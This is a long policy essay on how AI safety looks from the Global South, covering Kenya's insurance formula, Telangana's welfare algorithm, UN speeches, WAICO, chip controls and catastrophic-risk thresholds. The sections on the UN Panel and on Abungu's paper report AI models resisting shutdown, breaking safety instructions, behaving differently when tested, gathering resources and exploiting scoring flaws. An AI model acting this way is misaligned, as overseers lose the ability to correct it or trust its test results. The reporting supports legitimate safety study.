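Khaoya's reasoning depended on appeals. The authority says that any member can ask for a review and get a prompt response, that the government pays for households it identifies as destitute, and that others can pay in instalments. But Lighthouse Reports (2026) describes how Florence Atieno, a woman in a poor part of Nairobi, used the automated appeal line when she was pregnant and struggling to pay, and the system turned her down without giving a reason. Her case alone can't show how often this happens, and Bosire's account of the authority's reply includes no figure for successful appeals.

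People can't easily appeal against a formula without knowing what is in it. The government published an equation in its official gazette in March 2024, but a hospital association chairman told The Elephant that it might as well have been in ancient Egyptian. The equation referred to household "indicators" without naming them. The reporters asked for the details under Kenya's Access to Information Act in August 2025 and got no answer. After they complained, the Ombudsman ordered the authority to respond, and they received the list in November, a year after families had started paying.

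This supports Orembo's point that disclosure isn't enough, though Kenya doesn't quite match her description of a country without a safe background. Its information law, Ombudsman and journalists all worked in the end, but they were slow, and the authority stood by the formula when the findings came out in May 2026.

In the Indian state of Telangana, the remedy came from a court. The state government checks applicants for subsidised food with Samagra Vedika, a system that searches up to 30 government databases and uses machine learning to decide which records belong to the same person. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (Pulitzer Center, 2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow who shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The system had wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner, Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule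 the software if they gave reasons, but in her case they accepted the match.

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck 1.9 million food cards that it had cancelled since 2016. Nearly 492,000 people applied. By July officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%. The state had previously said that the software matched a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 7.5% counts only people who reapplied and were accepted, and officials may have cancelled some cards for other reasons. Testing the software directly would show how often it makes errors, but the state refused to release the code, and Amnesty International (2024) abandoned an audit because it couldn't get access.

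Bee found the car's real owner and took the proof to the officials. They admitted the mistake, then refused her, saying her family earned too much, which the reporters say was also wrong. She was still waiting for her card in January 2024.

### The African risk map and the Brookings series

The map of African risks that Segun and colleagues drew up, using the International AI Safety Report's three categories, extends well beyond public services.

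| Category | Some of the African risks on the map |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election; deepfakes in Ghanaian mobile-money scams; abusive fake images of women in politics and journalism; extremist propaganda |
| Malfunction | Diagnostic tools that stop when the power fails; models that perform badly because their training data is mostly European and American; moderation software that missed hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war |
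| Systemic risks | Loss of outsourced office work; carbon emissions and water use; electronic waste |

Some of the map's entries fit their categories badly. For example, it lists dependence on American and Chinese technology companies under malicious use, but a country can come to depend on a foreign cloud provider that intends no harm. The map is also a collection of examples, so a government can't use it to determine which risk is the largest.

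The same paper reports that only 26.8% of the African states measured (11 of 41) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers counted a country if they found a government framework, government action or work by outside groups. Their evidence covers November 2021 to November 2023, so the figure misses later work such as South Africa's 2024 policy framework.

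Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three. It launched the health insurance formula less than a year after the data collection ended. The index usefully measures whether anyone is working on AI safety, but a country can score well on it and still ignore a warning about a particular system.

Other regions have different priorities. In February 2025, Okolo commissioned essays for Brookings from six authors covering Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Oceania. By her account, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon want Southeast Asia to test models in its own languages, and Maia Levy Daniel wants Latin American countries to write rules that suit their circumstances. Grace Chege examines Africa's dependence on the producers of openly available models. Ben Kereopa-Yorke approaches safety in Oceania through Indigenous ideas of environmental justice and control over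 data. Craig Ramlal wants the Caribbean to make AI as well as supply data for it.

Developers like to report how their models do on the American bar exam, and Okolo's own proposals include adding exams such as the West African school certificate. That would show whether a model knows things that matter in Ghana or Nigeria. But it would test only the model, so it wouldn't show whether a Nigerian welfare office corrects the model's mistakes.

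### Does every bad policy become an AI safety problem?

A sceptic could say that if Kenya's premiums are a matter of AI safety, so is every bad policy that a ministry runs on a computer. The term would then be too broad to help anyone decide what to test.

Orembo defines deployment risk as requiring an AI system, which excludes cruel policies that don't use AI and many digital failures. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, discusses an attendance app that requires workers to submit two selfies a day or go without pay. A worker who loses her wages because the app failed to upload a photograph is seriously harmed, but the failure need not involve AI.

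The limit is harder to apply to Kenya. Economists at the World Bank developed proxy means testing in the 1990s, and a clerk with a printed table of weights and a pocket calculator could produce the same premiums. One way to separate the effects of AI from those of policy is to ask what would change if that clerk did the work. Kenyan law would still set the minimum premium at 300 shillings, so a household living on 6,000 shillings a month would pay 5% of its income even if the estimate were perfect. The clerk would also overestimate the incomes of the poor. But a government could hardly send clerks to assess almost every household in the country, and a clerk who visited a family that skipped meals might have noticed that the estimate was wrong.

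The software in Telangana wrongly identified Bee as a car owner, a mistake that an official visiting her home would probably have avoided. Her case is plainly an AI safety problem, while Kenya's formula is only partly one and Kenya's minimum premium is not one.

Segun and colleagues limit the term by severity instead, to "significant threats" that AI systems pose to the security of people and the environment. They don't say how many people a threat must harm, or how badly, to be significant, and the threats they map range from armed drones to job losses at call centres. One of them, Scott Timcke, opposes a narrow reading. He said at a 2025 webinar that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some," as quoted in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*.

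Other critics prefer to treat these harms as violations of rights. IDR's *India's digital welfare system is quietly eroding people's basic rights* argues that when a fingerprint scanner fails and a woman goes without her rations, the state has denied her right to food, and that courts should judge the technology by constitutional standards. This avoids the problem of definition, because her right is the same whether the fault lay in a neural network or a broken scanner. But courts usually act after people have already gone hungry, as happened in Telangana.

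A safety test can come earlier, but Kenya's experience suggests that the testers would also need the power to delay a launch. Orembo wants African institutions that can produce their own evidence about imported systems. IDinsight did roughly that for a Kenyan system, using its own survey, and warned officials before the launch, but it had no power to delay them. A safety institute that could only give advice would have been in the same position.

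## Governments that count lack of access to AI as the main harm

Government systems harmed the families in Kenya and Telangana, but many governments worry more about lacking access to AI. They argue that exclusion from AI is itself a danger, and that safety rules written by the leading countries can keep other countries from catching up.

Lack of access to AI can cause harm that is easy to overlook. A rural hospital might see 500 cases of tuberculosis a year, of which its overworked staff detect 60%. If a new tool would raise that to 90%, getting it two years late would mean missing 300 people whom the tool would have caught. No safety institute would have a record of these missed cases, because no AI system caused them. The figure of 300 depends on the tool working as well in that hospital as it did for its developers, which the Kenyan and Indian cases give some reason to doubt.

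The claim about safety rules needs separate evidence, since a country can lack AI because it is short of money or electricity.

### Six governments at the United Nations

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements that eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers made in September 2026 at the General Assembly and a Security Council briefing. Some wanted stronger controls. Türkiye's president, for example, asked for a UN convention. Six others worried more about exclusion or restriction, but they wanted quite different things.

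Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo put access first. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, said he didn't want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Congolese prime minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka made almost the same point and backed a proposed fund for capacity-building. She also linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt. She was asking for a larger place in the industry the mines supply, whereas critics of extraction see the mines as part of the harm AI does.

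India wants control as well as access. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them. A cheap subscription to an American chatbot might satisfy much of Bangladesh's request but would do little for India's, because the American company could change or withdraw the model. India doesn't reject safety rules. In the Permanent Mission of India's *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (2025), an Indian official recalled Prime Minister Modi's call for standards that address risks and for benefits that everyone can reach.

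Nigeria objected to the fearful tone of the discussion about AI. Delivering President Bola Tinubu's address to the UN General Assembly, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and blamed much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026).

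The knife comparison works for misuse, where the danger does depend on who holds the tool. It doesn't address loss of control, since a knife can't act on its own, or scale, since an attacker with a knife can't reach thousands of hospitals at once. Still, Nigeria doesn't oppose all rules. Ojoko (2025), in *G20*, reports that Tinubu had backed global ethical standards ten months earlier and said AI must remain "a servant of humanity". A United Nations (2025) summary of Nigeria's previous General Assembly address records a demand that AI stand for "Africa Included".

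Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went much further. He argued that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. He objects to control by any government, including his own, so a fairer distribution of power between North and South wouldn't resolve his objection. If an AI agent mistakenly empties an Argentine's bank account, limited liability may also mean that the victim recovers less from the company that ran it.

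Pakistan's position is the closest to the frontier safety agenda. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he wanted people to keep control of AI at every stage and to limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. He also called cyberattacks on critical infrastructure a growing danger. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace and hold others back with restrictions, he said, a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion.

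These governments would probably split over any specific proposal, such as an international body that had to test every very powerful model before release. Milei would object on principle. Dar could support it if Pakistan had a real say in how it worked, and Jaishankar might want India to run its own tests. Rahman would have little reason to object unless the tests made AI more expensive or slower to arrive in Bangladesh.

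### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, around this discontent. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for global rules that balance innovation with safety. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* quotes him as saying that AI should remain under human control and be developed "as an international public product". In this view, AI that serves only a few countries has failed even if it never causes an accident, so development and safety belong together. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that President Xi Jinping said a year later that AI shouldn't be a "solo performance" by one country.

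The contrast with Washington helps China's case. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, openly available models as a public good that could reduce inequality. In September, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

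Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Dar signed for Pakistan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more governments, including those of Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July. China ratified the agreement in November, when WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), a blog post about a Chinese foreign ministry briefing.

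The benefits to those members are less clear. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the aims as more cooperation, wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI. Mchunu reports that the ministry wants the organisation to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South. A Togolese minister can't plan around these aims without knowing how much computing power, money or training Togo will receive. As of November, China was still promising to get the organisation running, so there are no results to judge.

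The founding agreement is similarly general about safety, at least as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises it in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Under the agreement, the organisation should guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" and put people at the centre. The summary doesn't define "safe", name any dangers or mention tests. Almost any government could sign that, whether it worried about biological weapons or criticism of its president. The summary also doesn't mention human rights.

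China has its own interests here. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that it "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", and TNW reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process. Yet AI hasn't left China behind. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries, including Japan and all of Europe, share the remaining tenth. Segun and colleagues warn that the dominance of Chinese cloud companies creates problems of sovereignty and risk management for African regulators, and they accuse both China and the United States of "something of a digital land grab".

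Some governments deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, at the partnership's June 2026 summit. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. This is sensible for a country that wants access, because a second supplier makes it harder for the first to cut that country off.

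### How a safety rule becomes a gate

A security rule has already held back a technology that India wanted. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then agreed to restrict nuclear sales, and India found it much harder to buy reactors and fuel until they made an exception for it in 2008. The restrictions slowed India's nuclear power programme, but the exporters had a good reason for them.

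Export controls on AI chips raise the same difficulty. American officials restrict sales of the most advanced chips mainly to keep them from China's armed forces, and a chip sold to a third country can end up in China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have let 18 allies and partners buy such chips fairly freely while capping sales to most other countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. If the rule had stayed in place, an Indian company with no military customers could have been unable to buy enough chips because of what others might do with them.

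Access to chips depends on more than security. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the United Arab Emirates won looser chip curbs after giving support in the Iran conflict. If that support was the reason, officials were rewarding a friendly country rather than judging the chips less dangerous. Pax Silica may also favour its members without banning anything. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department wants to fund a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and expanding to other members if it works. Countries outside the partnership could still buy them, but might wait longer.

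Licensing would work differently, by adding costs. Suppose a country required a licence for every new language model, and the tests and paperwork cost $10 million. That is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $20 million one, so the rule would barely affect the largest companies but would stop most universities. Legislators can avoid this by requiring licences only for the most powerful models, though smaller developers will eventually reach any fixed limit as training gets cheaper. Licensing is meant to prevent the release of dangerous models because a developer can't easily undo a release.

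The United States has no such requirement for now. Tanner and colleagues note that President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. That could help American agencies prepare for a model that is good at finding software flaws. A government in Dhaka or Kinshasa, which may run the same software, has no equivalent right to early access.

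A developer may also restrict release by giving a powerful model to selected organisations first. If the model can break into computers, this gives maintainers of widely used software time to fix its flaws before criminals get the same help. A bank in Lagos benefits from those fixes if it uses that software and installs the updates promptly. But if it relies on a local firm's program, the organisations with early access may never examine that program. Including some maintainers from poorer countries in the first group would reduce this problem without opening the model to everyone.

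In the clearest case from 2026, an American export control directive over the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models led the company to suspend access for a time. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution called this an "embargo" in the title of a July essay, listed by Tanner and colleagues, and added that it hurt the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

The episode supports Jaishankar's case for national models. A foreign hospital that had built its records system on one of these models could have lost access to it through a decision its own government had no part in. The security concern was real, since someone who gets past the safeguards may obtain help that the developer meant to refuse. But a user in Ohio can exploit such a flaw as easily as one in Lagos, so an export control, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, is an awkward remedy. The case shows that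 one government can cut off other countries' access, but it isn't evidence that officials wanted to keep poorer countries behind, and they did restore access.

Openly available models, such as those that China promotes, are one way to avoid foreign control over access to AI. Once a hospital has downloaded a model onto its own computers, no official in Washington or Beijing can take it away. For the same reason, nobody can withdraw the model from a criminal who has learned to remove its safeguards. A government therefore has to give up some protection from foreign decisions or some protection from misuse.

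Dar's warning also conflates two policies with opposite effects. Suppose the leading developers are three years ahead of a laboratory in Islamabad and agree to stop building stronger models for one year. The laboratory's models are far below the limit, so it can carry on, and the gap shrinks to about two years. If the leaders continue and their governments block chip sales to the laboratory, the gap grows. Slowing the frontier becomes gatekeeping only if the leaders exempt themselves, for example by using stronger models privately, or if they combine the pause with restrictions on everyone behind them. Pakistan could therefore make its support for a pause depend on those details, which is roughly what Dar proposed.

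Safety rules also can't explain most of the gap. Chip controls have constrained China, but Bangladesh would still have few large data centres if every government abolished its AI safety rules, because it would still need the money to build them and the electricity to run them. The gatekeeping argument is strongest for countries like India that could afford to compete, and weaker for the poorest countries, which need cheaper electricity and trained staff more urgently than unrestricted chip exports.

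### Police cameras in Uganda and Zimbabwe

The most serious objection to the access-first position is that a state can be a danger to its own citizens and may want AI for purposes they fear. When ministers talk about a country's right to technology, they usually mean the state's right.

Police in Uganda have used facial recognition cameras from Huawei. Segun and colleagues cite a 2020 report, published after anti-government protests, in which the police said the cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists objected because of the government's human rights record. The police figure doesn't show how many of the suspects were protesters or how many the software misidentified. The evidence from Zimbabwe is weaker because it consists only of activists' fears, in 2024, that the authorities would use facial recognition cameras in the city of Bulawayo for surveillance.

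Even so, both cases are a problem for anyone who measures progress by access. Uganda and Zimbabwe obtained an advanced technology from abroad, so the cameras count as a success by that measure, but a protester in Kampala might have been safer if an exporter had refused to sell them. As with Shettima's knife, the effect depends on who holds the technology, and his speech assumes that governments are among those who will use it well.

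Nigeria's government has given its citizens some reason to doubt that. Segun and colleagues report that in 2022 it asked Twitter for access that would let officials delete posts they considered inappropriate or hostile to the government. The request came under Tinubu's predecessor and didn't involve AI, but a government that wanted this power could use AI to help decide which posts to delete.

Researchers and campaigners in the same region ask instead for protection. Segun and colleagues begin their five-point plan for Africa with the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects. The Kenyan groups that sued over the national digital identity system wanted protection from their own government. This difference between governments and other groups may extend beyond Africa, since governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the UN's consultation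 before Geneva, while most other groups put safety first.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though. Like the governments, Segun and colleagues want Africa to control its own digital infrastructure and resent dependence on American and Chinese companies. Researchers and campaigners also can't simply claim to speak for the public. Voters elected the governments of India and Argentina, and a farmer in Bihar may care more about getting useful crop advice on her phone than about facial recognition in a distant city.

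Refusing to export AI would be a poor way to protect citizens from their governments. A ban broad enough to keep language models from the Ugandan police would also keep them from Ugandan hospitals, and a ban on police facial recognition alone would work only if Chinese suppliers joined it. Attaching conditions to aid is more promising. The capacity-building fund that Suminwa supports could pay for both a data centre and a data protection authority with enough staff to inspect police cameras. The UN counts such authorities as part of capacity-building, but a government that uses cameras against its opponents is unlikely to ask for one.

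## The case for putting catastrophic risk first, in the North and the South

Governments that ask for more AI and campaigners who ask for protection from it agree that the narrow meaning of "AI safety" leaves out too much. Someone can accept that refused grants and wrong insurance premiums are serious harms and still want safety institutes to put catastrophic risk first. Those who hold this view include African researchers who expect their own countries to suffer most in a catastrophe.

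One argument for putting catastrophic risk first is that some harms are irreversible. The Australian government eventually refunded the money it had wrongly demanded from welfare recipients, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. The difference is one of degree, since a child who goes hungry while her family waits for a refund may never fully recover. Still, a government can learn from its early welfare mistakes and make fewer later, while it may not get the chance to apply what it learns from the release of a virus.

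Catastrophes also cross borders. Kenya's premium formula hurts Kenyans, and Kenya's parliament can change it. A virus or a self-spreading cyberattack would reach countries that had no part in building the model and no say over its release.

Few organisations can test AI models for catastrophic risks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts who assess the evidence for member states, reported in July that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. By contrast, Kenya already had an Ombudsman and journalists who could investigate a premium formula, though slowly. If a safety institute moves its staff from pathogen tests to loan software, hardly anyone else can take over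 the pathogen tests.

Defining safety broadly also makes it hard to specify what anyone must do. By contrast, *California SB 53* (2025) narrowly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

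If the law required reports of any "harm", officials would soon have far too many to read. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN Panel. If one in 10,000 of them were harmed in a given week, officials would receive 100,000 reports that week and might miss one about a pathogen.

### What the UN Panel found about control

These arguments matter only if a catastrophe is a realistic possibility. The UN Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will obey their instructions, and there is growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and may behave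 differently as a result.

That last finding makes loss of control more worrying, but it also makes a passing test result less reassuring, so a government that puts catastrophic risk first still needs better tests than it has now.

The Panel cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, agents that can complete one-hour tasks would be able to complete eight-hour tasks in 12 to 21 months. An agent that works alone for a day can make many more decisions before anyone checks them than one that works alone for an hour.

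The Panel's membership makes it harder to dismiss this concern as a preoccupation of a few rich countries. One of its chairs is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and eight members come from African countries. The members agreed only broadly with the report, so a particular member may not endorse the findings on control. They also considered other dangers serious, and the same summary covers deepfake sexual abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs.

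None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. One that would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year if its annual chance is 1 in 1,000, but only 100 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. The first figure would justify putting catastrophe ahead of most other problems, but the second might not, and nobody can measure the chance directly. Governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act, which the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". This is a good reason to work on catastrophic risk now, but it doesn't establish how much of the budget that work should get.

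### Six dangers of highly capable AI

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue from a Southern perspective for concentrating on the most advanced systems. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and expected such systems within five to ten years.

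It describes six dangers. The economic one is that automation could undercut the many poorer countries that compete by offering cheap labour. If a company in London can automate the work it now sends to a call centre in Manila, it no longer needs the call centre, and the profits from automation go mainly to countries that own the technology.

The second danger is deadlier wars. Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries could get advanced weapons despite the cost, because prices fall, smugglers adapt commercial products, and foreign powers supply the sides they favour. They mention accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have supplied drones and weapons to the factions in Sudan.

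They also fear that AI could make dictatorships last longer. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire. Machines that the ruler controls wouldn't refuse out of conscience. This is a stronger worry than cheaper surveillance, because the chance that police and soldiers will refuse is one of the last protections people have when courts and elections fail.

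The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. They add that less schooling may make people easier to manipulate, but their evidence for this comes from studies of misinformation. A months-long friendship with a chatbot may work quite differently from a false news story. The fifth danger is that models trained mostly on Western text and feedback will push other cultures further aside.

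The last danger is mass death. An AI system might learn a goal that its developers didn't intend, then resist shutdown and gather resources to pursue it. Abungu and colleagues think this could cause human extinction. They call mass deaths in the South especially unjust when the technology comes from the North and mainly benefits it. They also point out that many Southern communities have traditions of caring for future generations.

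Of the dangers the paper describes, only mass death fits loss of control as British officials understood it before Bletchley, though the section on war also covers the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. The economic and cultural dangers belong to the wider meaning of safety. The paper therefore counts many kinds of harm as safety issues but focuses on a narrow range of AI systems. A labour ministry that followed its advice would study how frontier models might affect call-centre jobs, but would leave Kenya's simple premium formula to other bodies.

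Abungu and colleagues argue that general concern about AI isn't enough because a country can do little about highly capable AI systems after their release. People can get around a ban on an online model with a virtual private network, and the computers that run it may be abroad. They therefore want Southern governments to influence developers early. They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, national policies that address it, and coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments.

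It is less convincing about why those companies and governments would listen. If ten African governments asked an American developer to delay a model, the developer might lose few customers by refusing. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) had already asked how countries that don't build advanced AI might influence the governance of catastrophic risk.

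### When 5% of GDP is the line

The African paper on severe harm that Abungu co-wrote in 2026 is much stricter about which harms count. Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as a material risk that a frontier system causes the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic loss and damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. They also count hundreds of deaths or grave injuries if these occur within weeks.

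They chose the economic measure because the effect of a fixed loss depends on the size of a country's economy. A loss of $200 billion would be about one and a half times Kenya's annual output, but about 6% of the United Kingdom's. OpenAI's safety framework sets its economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a disaster could wreck most African economies without reaching it.

California's threshold of $1 billion is much lower but has the same problem. Suppose a country has a $10 billion economy and only one large port, and a model helps criminals shut the port down for a month. The attack ruins $100 million of equipment and causes $500 million in lost trade and wages. The total of $600 million is 6% of GDP, which is above the African threshold of 5% but below California's $1 billion. Only the $100 million would clearly count toward California's threshold, because SB 53 covers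 property damage and not lost output.

The gap is widest for the smallest countries. São Tomé and Príncipe has a GDP of about $822 million, so its 5% threshold is roughly $41 million. A loss equal to its entire annual output would still be less than $1 billion.

The two thresholds are equal at a GDP of $20 billion, and the African one is higher for larger economies. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so the African threshold of 5% is about $6.5 billion there. Property damage of $2 billion in Kenya could meet California's definition but not the African one.

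The African death threshold is also higher than California's. An attack that kills 80 people in a day would meet SB 53's threshold but neither of the two that Ireri and colleagues use.

| Definition | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic line | That line in a $10 billion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of GDP | $500 million |
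| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 in a single incident | More than $1 billion in property damage | Over 10% of GDP |
| OpenAI's framework, as Ireri and colleagues describe it | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Many times GDP |

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures as California. Ireri and colleagues give New York's figure as 100 deaths or serious injuries, which was correct for the original law. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the change to more than 50. California's figure also changed from an earlier draft, which required more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators evidently had no scientific reason to pick one exact number.

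The two sets of thresholds also serve different purposes. California's law mainly requires developers to plan and report, which is a small burden compared with a disaster, so a low death threshold makes sense. Ireri and colleagues want to decide which dangers a small number of African researchers should investigate first, and a low threshold would include too many.

They based their count on recent African disasters. In the Ethiopian town of Axum, attackers killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in November 2020, and Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis killed at least 3,000 people in five months. But they also mention Burundi's 2015 crisis, which killed 700 to 1,000 people within a year and would probably fall short of both counts. A reader could reasonably think that a threshold that excludes it is too high.

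Ireri and colleagues adjust the economic threshold for a country's size, but not the death threshold. This is defensible because a death is equally bad in any country, but a lost billion dollars is much harder for a small country to replace.

### Amplification and suddenness

A harm that is large enough must still meet two conditions. The first is amplification, meaning the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. The second is suddenness, meaning the harm happens quickly enough to seem like a break from what came before.

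Suppose a militia would have killed 1,500 people, but AI-written propaganda in local languages brings in recruits and the toll rises to 2,500. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the case passes the first test because AI pushed the toll over the threshold. Now suppose the militia would have killed 2,500 people anyway and the propaganda raises the toll to 4,000. AI has caused more deaths than in the first case, but the case fails because the toll would have crossed the threshold without it. Measuring the deaths that AI adds would avoid this odd result. SB 53 has a looser test, since the model only has to contribute materially to the harm.

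The suddenness test excludes a system that causes 1,000 deaths over a decade. Ireri and colleagues would call that a societal impact, and they assume people can manage slow harm more easily than sudden harm. This is often true, but it depends on somebody noticing the slow harm and having the means to stop it. Orembo doubts that countries with weak institutions meet those conditions.

Both tests exclude most of the harms that other critics want safety to cover. Kenya's premium formula isn't frontier AI, and a ministry that wrongly refuses grants usually causes harm gradually. Ireri and colleagues accept these exclusions because they want to put scarce resources where the risk is greatest.

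They still think that frontier testers overlook African conditions, and they illustrate the danger with malaria. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a global campaign to eradicate the disease, using much the same methods everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where more people were exposed to the same disease and health systems were too weak to treat existing cases.

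The paper doesn't extend this reasoning to the causes of misalignment, an AI system's failure to do what people intend. A model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its scoring will do so "in Lagos or London". African languages and conditions may expose a fault that tests elsewhere missed, but the model would have that fault wherever it was used. If this is right, Californian research on loss of control also protects Kenyans, and people in California could be warned by a failure found in Kenya.

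### How researchers would look for a severe risk

Ireri and colleagues recommend several methods of threat modelling for finding severe risks before they happen. Threat modelling means working out how a danger could lead to harm. A government might use these methods to assess whether AI-written incitement could cause mass killing around an election in a region where few people are online.

The cheapest method is reference class forecasting, which needs only desk research and public records. Researchers start from how often an outcome occurred in similar cases. If 3 of 20 comparable elections led to mass killing, they would start with a 15% chance and adjust it for what AI changes. The method works poorly when there are few past cases or the technology is really new.

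In structured expert elicitation, specialists estimate probabilities, and researchers give more weight to the estimates of those who did well on questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues propose that AI experts abroad estimate what a model can do and local conflict analysts estimate what would follow. If the AI experts give a 50% chance that the model can write convincing incitement in the local language, and the analysts give such incitement a 10% chance of causing mass killing, the combined chance is 5%, which neither group could have estimated alone.

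Scenario planning means preparing for several possible futures. In this region, researchers might trace how a false message could spread from a foreign chatbot to a local radio station and then by word of mouth. A plan to label false posts online would do little for people who heard the message on the radio.

System-theoretic process analysis examines who is supposed to control a system and how that control could fail. For example, an official might have to approve every public warning that an AI system drafts, but work in an office that loses power for six hours a day. Ireri and colleagues recommend this method for countries with weak state capacity, along with designs that stay safe when no person is available to step in. For places already in conflict, they suggest combining several methods so that the analysis covers local grievances and outside support for armed groups.

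Researchers with little money can begin with a quick assessment and study in depth only the risks that might cross a threshold. The paper explains how to find severe risks but doesn't estimate how common they are. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers how AI worsens existing dangers, so it could miss an unprecedented one.

### South Africa's guardrails and Türkiye's convention

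Some governments outside the main AI powers want international controls too. Before the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, South Africa's ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, said AI could have a "devastating impact" without guardrails. He cited technology companies' own calls to slow down because of "uncontrolled models and some rogue behaviour", and wanted the Assembly to commit countries to developing a global framework (Molobela 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*).

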